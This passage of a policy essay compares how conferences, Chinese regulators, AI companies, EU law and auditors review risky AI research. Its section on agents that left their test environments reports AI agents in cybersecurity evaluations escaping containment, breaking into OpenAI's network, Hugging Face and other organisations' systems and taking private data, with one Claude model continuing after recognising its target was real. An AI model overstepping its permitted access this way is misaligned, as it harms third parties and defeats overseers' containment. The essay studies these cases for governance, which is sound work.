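Disclosure would be the easiest to introduce, and it directly addresses the concessions that authors can abandon after a rejection. It relies on authors' honesty, though conferences could check their claims against ICLR's public record. Mistaken flags would also have wider consequences, so authors would need a quick way to clear them.

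Early review would do the most good but would be by far the hardest to carry out. It would turn a conference into something close to a research ethics committee for the whole field. If each of the 21,575 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025 had needed two ethics reviewers, and each reviewer had taken five papers, the conference would have needed more than 8,600 reviewers. It had 396 ethics reviewers in 2023. A short form to pick out the riskier projects would reduce the load, but researchers do not always know a year ahead where they will publish, or whether a project will produce a paper.

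### Problems in the data and harm in the world

Conferences are much better at dealing with problems in how researchers obtained and described their data than with harm that other people may cause later. The 2021 chairs reported that reviewers commonly found authors using withdrawn data sets, gathering information about people without regard for consent, infringing copyright, mistreating annotators, or not explaining where their data came from. An ethics reviewer can usually confirm such faults from the paper or by asking the authors, who are responsible for them and can often address them, for example by replacing a data set or restricting access to it. The confirmed problems in 2022 were all in the data sets track, where reviewers also raised questions about web scraping, privacy and storage.

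Conference ethics review has limits. NeurIPS did not require authors to use an IRB, because access to one varies so much between countries. NAACL's ethics chairs treated reusing an existing scraped dataset differently from scraping a new one to distribute, since the field had not yet agreed on rules for either.

In 2021, reviewers flagged 52 papers for possible harm from applications, more than for any other concern. But they can't establish how other people will use a general method, and authors can't control it, so the usual remedy is to add a paragraph about the risk to the paper. That paragraph may help build support for better laws, as Hecht and colleagues hoped, or prompt readers to guard against the danger, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

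The wider influence of these reviews is also hard to trace. The 2022 chairs wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own reviews, but in Stanford's own account, its Ethics and Society Review grew out of a failed grant application.

### The three sample projects at NeurIPS

The training method would fall within the scope of ethics review at NeurIPS, which covers all submitted research, whether or not it involves human subjects. The checklist would prompt the group to consider negative effects, but going by earlier papers, the group would probably write about lower costs and energy savings. One team in 2021 presented its cheaper algorithm as the remedy for the environmental impact of training large models. A technical reviewer would be unlikely to flag the paper. If one did, an ethics reviewer might ask for a few sentences on fraud, and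 the programme committee would then judge the paper on its technical merits. Rejecting the paper would achieve little, since the group could post the method online the same day.

The face data set would get the closest attention. NeurIPS now requires new data sets to come with information about responsible use in a standard machine-readable file, according to a notice from its blog on Feedbagel. Reviewers in the data sets track flag papers more often than those in the main track, and the organisers have searched for terms such as "facial recognition" to catch papers that reviewers miss. An ethics reviewer could ask how the team got the photographs, whether the people in them had agreed, and who could download the collection. The committee could make vetted access a condition of acceptance, or reject the paper for a gross violation. This is more than an American IRB would normally do. But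 the researchers would already have copied the photographs, and if they disliked the conditions they could withdraw the paper and release the collection anyway.

A reviewer assessing the flaw-finding agent would probably think first of attackers. The 2021 chairs listed poor handling of security vulnerabilities as a common fault, including attacks on working systems that authors had not properly reported before publication. An ethics reviewer could therefore ask about disclosure, as a security conference would, and about any plan to release the agent. The seal on the test environment would get less attention, because the guidelines on research practice mostly cover data and reproducibility, not what a system does during an experiment. Ethics reviewers do not have to read the whole paper and, like reviewers at the security conferences, would not learn of an escape that the authors left out.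 A company could also avoid such questions by keeping the work private.

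## China's ethics review of AI research

China requires companies as well as universities to put risky AI research through ethics review. Companies can therefore avoid scrutiny less easily than they can with conference review, which they escape by not submitting a paper. Committees may consider projects without human subjects, weigh their value to society and reject them. The rules come from a 2023 document on science in general and a 2026 document on AI. They set out a detailed procedure, but there is hardly any public evidence yet of how committees have used it.

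### The general measures of 2023

Ten government, academic and military bodies drew up China's general measures for science and technology ethics review in September 2023, and the measures took effect that December. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Review covers research involving people, their personal data or laboratory animals, as well as other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A Chinese committee can therefore review a project because of its possible risks even if it has no human subjects, whereas an American board first asks whether a project has any.

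The research leader first assesses the research, using a method that the committee supplies, and applies for review if the project falls within the scope. The system has the same weakness as Germany's, because a researcher who sees no risk will not apply.

Organisations that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee if their research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the measures do not define. A committee needs at least seven members, including scientists, experts in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other organisations. Decisions need the approval of two-thirds of the members present. The organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days and report on the committee's work by March 31 each year.

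The measures also list seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts, much like the lists that trigger special review in biology. Four are in the life sciences, such as altering the genes of human embryos, and three involve AI or the merging of people with machines.

### From application to decision under the AI measures

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted the AI measures on March 20, 2026, and published them in early April. The Chinese text appears in a bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an English translation. The measures apply to AI research and development within China that may pose ethical risks in the areas named in the 2023 rules or in the added area of human dignity. The 2023 rules still apply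 on matters the measures don't address.

Geopolitechs' introduction to the translation describes the duty to set up a committee as universal. But the article that sets out the duty refers back to the 2023 rule, so it seems to bind only organisations whose AI research involves sensitive areas. An August 2025 draft applied the duty to organisations with the "necessary prerequisites", according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text drops that wording, which a firm could have used to claim that it lacked the means to comply.

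Organisations with no committee or an inadequate one must hire an outside service centre, as must researchers who have no employer. Provincial authorities and ministries may set up these centres, which also offer training and advice. Unlike the draft, the final text bars a centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project.

The applicant submits a research plan covering the project's aims, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products, and expected uses and users. The applicant also submits an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them and responding to emergencies, and a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

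The draft would have required applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" as well as of intended use. The final text mentions only the expected application. A committee may still ask about misuse, because it has to weigh the project's risks against its benefits. But an applicant can fill in the form honestly without mentioning what criminals might do with the results, and criminal misuse is the most important downstream harm for much AI research.

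At least five members must attend a review meeting, and they must come from different fields, such as AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside experts may advise but not vote. If only five members attend, the two-thirds rule means that four must agree, so two doubters can hold up an approval. The committee concentrates on six matters:

1. Human well-being: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
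2. Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and what the team has done to prevent discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation".
3. Control: whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
4. Transparency: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, workings and risks, and tries to make its behaviour explainable.
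5. Accountability: whether logs record enough to trace a problem to its source, and whether the staff have suitable qualifications.
6. Privacy: whether the team adequately protects private data.

The review procedure depends on the project's risk and urgency. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it with reasons. Applicants have three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes back to the committee that made the decision.

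| Route | When it applies | Who reviews | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects within the scope | At least five members in a meeting | 30 days |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up without major changes | At least two members | 30 days |
| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with outside advisers if necessary | 72 hours |
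| Expert re-examination | Listed projects that have passed the first review | A panel of outside experts | A further 30 days |

Two members on the simplified route cannot refuse a project by themselves. If either objects or they disagree, it goes to a full meeting.

Review continues after approval. The research leader must report changes in risk promptly, and the committee normally checks each project at least every 12 months and can suspend or terminate the work. This partly answers the complaint that reviewers judge AI projects too early, but the measures do not define how large a "project" is. A company could submit a model's whole development as one project or each experiment separately, so a yearly check could cover very different amounts of work.

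### Listed research and the way around it

Three kinds of AI development need expert re-examination: human–machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. The committee checks these projects at least every six months.

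State-owned companies and institutions directly under the central government apply to the relevant ministry for expert re-examination, and others apply to the provincial authorities. Under the 2023 rules, the panel includes at least five leading specialists in the field and experts in areas such as ethics and law, and nobody may re-examine a project that their own committee reviewed. The panel considers whether the first review followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably, taking into account the needs of technology and the state of China's scientific development. Under that last phrase, a panel can approve a project because the country wants the technology.

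Many commercial systems may never reach a panel. The measures waive re-examination where another regime for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis (the technology behind deepfakes) already requires registration, filing or a licence and makes ethics a condition. The ministry says in its official explanation in *China Electronics News* (2026) that the waiver is meant to reduce the burden on companies. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, but the measures do not state which filings meet the condition.

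The waiver avoids duplicate paperwork and leaves the committee's first review in place. Its drawback is probably timing, because filing covers services that a company wants to offer. A regulator may therefore look at a nearly finished product, where outside experts would have looked at a research plan. Geopolitechs adds that companies must show proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the articles contains that requirement.

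The AI measures create no penalties but refer violations to four other laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules list the offences more clearly, including starting work without approval, going beyond the approved plan and forging documents. They also make each organisation responsible for investigating itself first. A company that skipped review could face serious consequences if it also leaked personal data, but the outcome is much less certain if it harmed nobody.

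### The official case

In its explanation of the measures, the ministry cites AI's rapid spread through the economy and the growing dangers of algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. It describes the measures as a more specific version of the 2023 rules, which covered every science and could not go into the particular features of AI. Wang (2026) argues in *防风险，AI要有伦理边界* ("AI needs ethical boundaries"), a state magazine article, that ethical risks call for more caution as AI becomes more autonomous and society depends on it more.

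The measures also have an industrial purpose. One chapter sets out plans for standards, training, testing tools and help for small firms, and the ministry argues that companies lack the tools and standards to manage ethical risks. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, quotes the expert Wei Yiming, who calls the measures an important extension of the country's research ethics system. The planned support could improve review, since a small firm with no ethicist needs advice more than another duty. But the ministry responsible for the AI industry's growth also leads the work of restraining it.

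### Judging social value and public order

American boards should not count long-range social effects against a project, but Chinese committees have to consider social value. The measures do not specify how to measure that value or how much risk a given benefit justifies. Stanford's panels have the same difficulty and handle it by negotiating specific commitments with researchers. A Chinese committee could do the same by using its option to ask for changes. Until there are standards or published cases, two committees could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same project.

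"Public order" is even less clear. It is one of the criteria for whether a project needs review, but it is not among the six matters the committee examines. A committee that reviewed a project because of a risk to public order would have to assess that risk under human well-being or control, with no definition of the term. Cautious members would probably judge the risk by what the authorities are known to dislike.

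CSET's summary of the 2025 draft describes the review as a check that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The articles do not contain that phrase, so it is CSET's interpretation. The strongest support for it is the list entry on public opinion. That entry covers systems that flood a country with false stories, which many people outside China would want reviewed, but it applies equally to systems that help citizens share complaints and organise a protest. None of the six matters mentions freedom of expression.

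Protecting political order is therefore very likely one of the aims, though not the only one, and the list gives it the heaviest form of review. Geopolitechs notes that the six matters broadly resemble the principles of the EU's AI Act and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, with more emphasis on control. Most of a committee's questions about an ordinary project would concern bias, logs and privacy.

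### How independent a company's committee can be

A committee inside a company has an advantage over a conference or a funder because it can examine work that the company will never publish. The measures require the employer to provide staff, offices and money, and to ensure that the committee can work independently. The 2023 rules add members from outside the organisation and require members with a conflict of interest to withdraw.

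These protections are weak when the company has a lot at stake. The company pays for the committee, and neither document prohibits it from choosing the members or replacing those who cause trouble. Members who work for the company and reject a valuable project would be blocking their own colleagues and managers. The appeal process does not involve outsiders. Expert panels provide an outside check, but only on listed projects and only after the committee has approved them.

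Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) provide the best figures on ethics committees, though these predate the AI measures. They surveyed 313 institutions between May and July 2024, about six months after the general measures took effect. All 53 medical institutions had an ethics committee, as did 86.9% of the universities and 77.8% of the research institutes. Only 17 of the 89 companies had one, and 13 of those 17 committees had fewer than the required seven members. Some institutions reported that standards varied, procedures were opaque and it was unclear how to hold violators to account.

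The sample came from holders of national grants in biomedicine and health, so it does not establish how many AI companies have committees. Biomedical firms are probably more used to ethics review than software firms, so committees may be less common among AI companies. The institutions also reported on themselves. Sixty-seven of the 89 companies reported some way of monitoring ethical risks, four times as many as had a committee. Some firms may manage risks well without a committee, but some may also have overrated themselves.

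### Practice since April 2026

In May the ministry started a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national zones for AI innovation. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), local authorities are to refine their own rules, guide organisations in setting up committees, explore building service centres and turn their review experience into technical standards. The ministry also wants a national network to monitor ethical risks.

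The service centres are still at an early stage. In August, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research arm of the ministry, was preparing to set one up and planned to speed up the work in the second half of the year, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). Small firms may therefore have had few places to send an application, although the measures had been in force since March.

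On August 26, vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that the government was organising several cities to practise AI ethics review (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). Yan does not give the number of committees registered, centres opened, or projects reviewed or refused. Neither these figures nor any study of how companies have complied since April seems to be public. The reports due by March 31, 2027 should contain some of this information, but neither document requires the government to publish them or a committee to publish its decisions.

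Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai are trying to automate part of ethics review. In July they released version 2.0 of Mirror, a system of AI agents built for this purpose (Fudan University, *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026*, 2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the new version extends to AI research, mainly medical applications. Mirror could help a committee with no AI specialist notice a missing emergency plan. CCTV gave no figures on how often Mirror's judgements match those of experienced reviewers, and a tool built on existing rules probably cannot settle what counts as social value.

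Expertise is a problem even in medicine, where China's review committees have had years of practice. In Zhang (2026), *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics"), the medical ethicist Liu Junrong described these committees' ability as uneven and urged them to bring in outside advisers for unfamiliar technologies. Liu also warned researchers against following an approved plan in form only.

### The three sample projects in China

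The group with the training method would first have to decide whether its work poses an ethical risk, and could reasonably conclude that it does not. If the group applied, the committee would probably choose the simplified route. Several of the six matters would hardly apply, because a method has no users who need to intervene in it. Two members might note the energy savings and approve the project within days. Fraud probably wouldn't come up, since nobody would list it as an expected use. A determined committee could still raise it under risks and benefits, and unlike a German committee, it could refuse the project.

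The face data set would need review. The 2023 rules treat research that uses personal information like research on people, with no exception for photographs on public web pages. The committee would ask where the pictures came from, whether the people in them had consented and how the team would protect the data. The team could also face real penalties in this case, because the law on personal information applies. Reviewers could consider misuse by stalkers and shops. It is harder to predict how they would judge police use, because they might count it as a contribution to public order, while a critic would count it as a harm.

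The Chinese rules compare best with the others in the case of the flaw-finding agent. They would apply even if a company owned the laboratory. American state laws also cover AI companies, but they rely on published safety frameworks and audits and do not require a committee to approve each project. The Chinese rules' questions about control would lead a committee to ask whether the test environment is sealed, whether staff can stop the agent, and what the team plans to do if it escapes. The logs required for accountability would help the team find out what the agent had done.

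The committee would have to raise the danger from attackers itself, because the final text no longer includes a question for applicants about misuse. It would also have to decide whether the agent belongs on the list as a highly autonomous system in a setting with safety risks. The Chinese word used there, *anquan*, means security as well as safety, which makes it easier to include an agent that breaks into computers. If the project is listed and the agent escapes, the authorities would hear about it, because a major change in risk requires a new review and another expert re-examination. If the project is not listed, the ethics measures require the research leader to tell only the company's own committee.

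## Review inside AI companies

Companies build most of the strongest AI models, and university ethics committees have no authority over those companies. The Common Rule seldom covers research that a company pays for itself, and research on a new training method would have no human subjects in any case. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015), a talk about Microsoft's system, pointed out that industry laboratories may have no ethics review process. Those that have one often copy the limits of university review, and the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises corporate committees on the same grounds as academic ones.

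China now requires companies to submit risky AI research to a committee. Elsewhere, companies have mostly designed their own checks, which they can change or drop. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind have each tried a different kind of check.

### Microsoft's programme for research on people

Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013. The programme advises, trains and reviews teams doing academic research, and supports an IRB that Microsoft registered with the US government in 2017, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*. Tsai described a submission system for web researchers, who often study people they never meet.

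The Stanford paper *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) praises Microsoft's review programme for taking "a more expansive view" than IRBs. Microsoft describes the programme more modestly, as help for teams that work with people or their data, with the aim of protecting research participants. That scope is wider than the Common Rule's, but it gives little reason to think reviewers would examine a training method.

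Microsoft's researchers can also assess the possible effects of using a particular data set by answering a set of questions, and nobody approves their answers. Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) tells them to use the answers in deciding how to do the work or describe its limits, and to go to the IRB for an official review.

Microsoft handles wider questions outside its registered IRB. In 2016 its president, Brad Smith, and the head of its research division, Eric Horvitz, founded the Aether committee (short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research"). Horvitz's website credits the committee with helping to develop Microsoft's AI principles and a separate review of sensitive uses of its technology. This is an insider's account, since Horvitz has chaired Aether. A committee led by a senior executive is also not independent of the business. The IRB has a somewhat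 better claim to independence because it must have an outside member, but its job is to protect human subjects.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In early 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The company feared that people would use the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months while partners studied the model and its own staff watched for misuse.

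OpenAI made every decision about the staged release of GPT-2 itself. Six months in, it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its mind. Outside partners provided evidence but had no power to stop a release, and OpenAI did not define how much misuse would be too much.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build a similar model without its help.

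The fear about GPT-2 itself therefore looks exaggerated. The evidence is imperfect, because OpenAI was checking its own forecast and could observe only the smaller versions before it released the largest. The delay may have prevented some misuse, though nothing in the record shows that it did. OpenAI also predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent. That prediction has held up much better, since fraudsters now use far stronger models. But holding back one model for nine months could do little to prevent misuse of the models that followed.

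Outsiders were divided at the time. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which also released a language model in stages. He applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. That defence is reasonable, provided that people also remember that the decision turned out to be overcautious.

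### Google's outside council and its sensitive topics

Google first tried outside advice. On March 26, 2019 it launched a council of eight people, including technology experts and digital ethicists, to make recommendations on subjects such as facial recognition. A controversy over two of the members followed immediately, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019). Google ended the council nine days after the launch, on April 4, in a note added to its announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The note said that the council could not work as intended and that the company was "going back to the drawing board". The members could only have advised Google, which had appointed them and could also dismiss them.

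Google introduced a stricter internal review the next year, this time with no outsiders. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The subjects included face analysis; sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation; bias in Google's own services; the oil industry; China; religion; and insurance. Google's stated reason, on an internal page, was that apparently harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

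On paper, Google's review process has some of what reformers want from an ethics committee. Google consulted its reviewers before the research began, and it chose which projects to review by topic, whether or not they involved human subjects. But ethics was only one of four grounds for concern, and the job of lawyers and public relations staff is to protect the company.

Reuters found three papers that Google had asked its researchers to soften. A manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, which choose what users see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had warned about disinformation and political polarisation, while the published version said the systems could promote accurate information and fairness. Researchers writing about translation toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. A third team, which had found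 that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, removed a passage on the legal risks.

Conference ethics reviewers mostly ask authors to say more about harm, but Reuters found three papers that Google's reviewers had softened. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, told Reuters that such interference could become "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, a senior executive, had said earlier that month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three papers are few compared with that number, though Reuters could find only the cases that employees were willing to disclose. Google's review clearly changed papers, and most ethics bodies can't show that they have any effect, but the known changes left readers with less information about harm.

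### Tighter publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

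*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new rules especially affected work that might reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. Even if the scientists' account is complete, a commercial embargo can reduce downstream harm by accident, because it delays criminals' access to new techniques as well as competitors'. The same rules could also hide a dangerous product fault from the public.

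Publication controls may drive researchers away. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks researchers' careers, found that DeepMind accounted for nearly half of the research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth by 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. But the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mainly blamed better pay elsewhere, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race, so it is unknown how much the rules contributed. Delaying papers for ethical reasons might also drive staff away.

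### Safety frameworks judge models

Leading developers now rely mostly on safety frameworks, documents in which a company names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and promises safeguards for any model that reaches one. Anthropic, for example, has a lower threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

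An ethics committee considers whether researchers should carry out a project. Company staff applying a framework instead test what a model can do once it exists, or nearly exists, and compare the results with the framework's threshold. This lets them measure an ability instead of predicting it from a proposal, a task at which most committees fail. But nobody asks whether the company should have trained the model, and staff cannot test a training method this way because it has no abilities. They may also never consider harms with no listed threshold, such as the effects of a face data set on the people in it.

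Checks before release also miss models that a company uses only internally. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* comments on a proposal for laboratories to share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. The commentary quotes Eli Tyre asking whether the proposal would cover a model used only inside a company to develop more powerful AI. OpenAI's worst known incident of 2026 made this a practical question.

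### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into computer systems, the agents got out of their test environment. They entered parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and obtained a limited amount of private data there. The model mainly responsible was built by OpenAI for research and not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

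OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how far the agents' activity went. Staff fixed the immediate fault and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

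The design of the test also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents seldom gave up on a task that seemed impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. A reviewer could have asked beforehand what an agent would do when it could not succeed. This is easy to see in hindsight, but the question requires only an understanding of the experiment, not a prediction about society.

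OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, beginning in April, Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner company running the environment had left it connected. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion.

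*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google reported in September, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems. Like the Medicare break-in, this is a clear example of conduct harm in research without human subjects.

The experiments were also safety tests. Companies need to know how well a model can attack computers before choosing its safeguards, and they remove some of the usual safeguards to find out. Anthropic acknowledged that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Following a safety framework therefore leads companies to run some of their most dangerous experiments, and somebody has to review the experiments as well as the results. Anthropic thought it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and watch the logs live, both of which a biosafety committee would recognise as containment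 measures.

Both companies were able to stop the work, and did so after the harm. OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its main training runs. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI models' behaviour and published their own report. Anthropic began talks with METR about a similar review that would include every transcript.

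### The EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. A company testing a commercial model would rely mainly on Article 2(8).

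The boundary was already unclear before the 2026 incidents. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, a discussion of medical AI, gives hypothetical ways around the law, such as adding live data to a simulated environment. The 2026 incidents involved an environment that its operators believed was sealed.

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped. An unnamed official at the European Commission, which enforces the Act for these models, answered that the Commission would not act against testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market,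 as happened with Hugging Face.

The Commission took a broader position with Soares, saying that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. This is hard to reconcile with the official's promise to leave testing alone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the point when something reaches the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

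Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural. The exception for real-world tests was probably written for planned trials, and an escape is not a trial. The Commission's better argument is that a company selling powerful models in Europe must assess their risks properly, and that an escape may be evidence that it did not. This argument is strongest for models already on sale and weakest for OpenAI's internal research model, although another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the incident.

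In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission says it is still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's account, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Enforcement also depends on what companies report, and Soares notes that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May.

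Even if the Commission wins the argument, no regulator will have to approve an experiment before it starts. A large fine might persuade companies to build better containment, but it would come after an escape.

### Auditors and what they can see

Outside checks are coming in the United States, some of them voluntary. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before there is agreement on what the auditors should check.

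Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require this.

An auditor could do more about conduct harm than a university committee. With proper access, an auditor can examine work that the company never publishes and compare what staff did with what the company promised, whether or not the research involves human subjects. OpenAI's warning from May did not lead to an adequate response, and auditors routinely check whether warnings reach the right people. Anthropic and its partner each misunderstood how the test environment was connected, and an auditor could ask for proof that somebody had tested the connection.

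Auditors are much less useful for deciding whether a project should go ahead. A company may run thousands of experiments between annual visits, and an audit report normally describes failures but does not stop the work. If auditors judge a company against its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass. The company may choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Rules on access, conflicts of interest and publication will matter more than whether the auditor is called independent.

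A committee could still refuse a project, but only if the company had to submit it and obey the decision. For dangerous tests, a sensible division of work would be for a small committee with the power to refuse to approve the containment plan, and for an auditor to check later that staff had followed it. The American requirements described here do not oblige companies to set up such a committee.

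### The three sample projects inside a company

A company would probably not put the training method through ethics review. A safety framework would apply only when somebody used the method to train a model. A company with DeepMind's publication rules might delay the paper for six months because the technique was valuable, which would also delay fraudsters' access to it. Meanwhile, the company could use the cheaper method immediately to build stronger models.

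The face data set would have triggered Google's 2020 review, because face analysis was on the list. Lawyers and public relations staff might well have opposed its release, since a collection of strangers' photographs is a legal and reputational risk. Blocking the release would have protected the people pictured. But the same staff could have objected to a paper showing that Google's own face recognition was biased, even though publishing it would have protected people. Microsoft's research programme already handles the kind of questions about personal data that the project would raise.

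A company's framework would measure how well the flaw-finding agent could break into systems, and running that test would itself be the risky part. Company engineers would know far more than a university committee about how the test environment was sealed, but they would also be under pressure to finish the tests. An auditor without that pressure could check their work, if the audit covered test environments and happened before the agent found a way out.

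## Proposed committees for AI research

No American company is required to get a committee's approval for a dangerous AI experiment, and most universities have no committee responsible for reviewing such work. Several groups have proposed such committees or alternatives to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to reform existing research ethics committees. Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) proposes a new kind of committee modelled mainly on the biosafety committees that approve work with engineered microbes. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) relies on advisers and funders instead of another central review body. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls for committees that can veto military and other harmful uses of research. A 2019 proposal by the philosophers John Basl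 and Eric Schwitzgebel aimed instead to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer.

| Design | Members | What triggers review | What reviewers see | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Existing committee, plus more disciplines and people the research affects | AI and data projects, with extra stages for risky ones | Proposal and impact statement, then the findings before publication | Approve, change or refuse; participants disagreed about refusal over social effects | Possibly several times the members' present hours, with pay |
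| Jordan | At least seven, with AI expertise and one or more outsiders | The system's risk group | A form on the system, its network access, risks and publication plan | Approval before work starts; a federal committee for high risks | Professional staff, paid from research overheads or review fees |
| National Academies | Funders' review panels with ethics and social science expertise; in-house advisers | Every computing grant proposal; advice on request | Proposal, interim reports and final report | Panels influence funding; advisers have none | Institutions pay for short consultations, grants for long ones |
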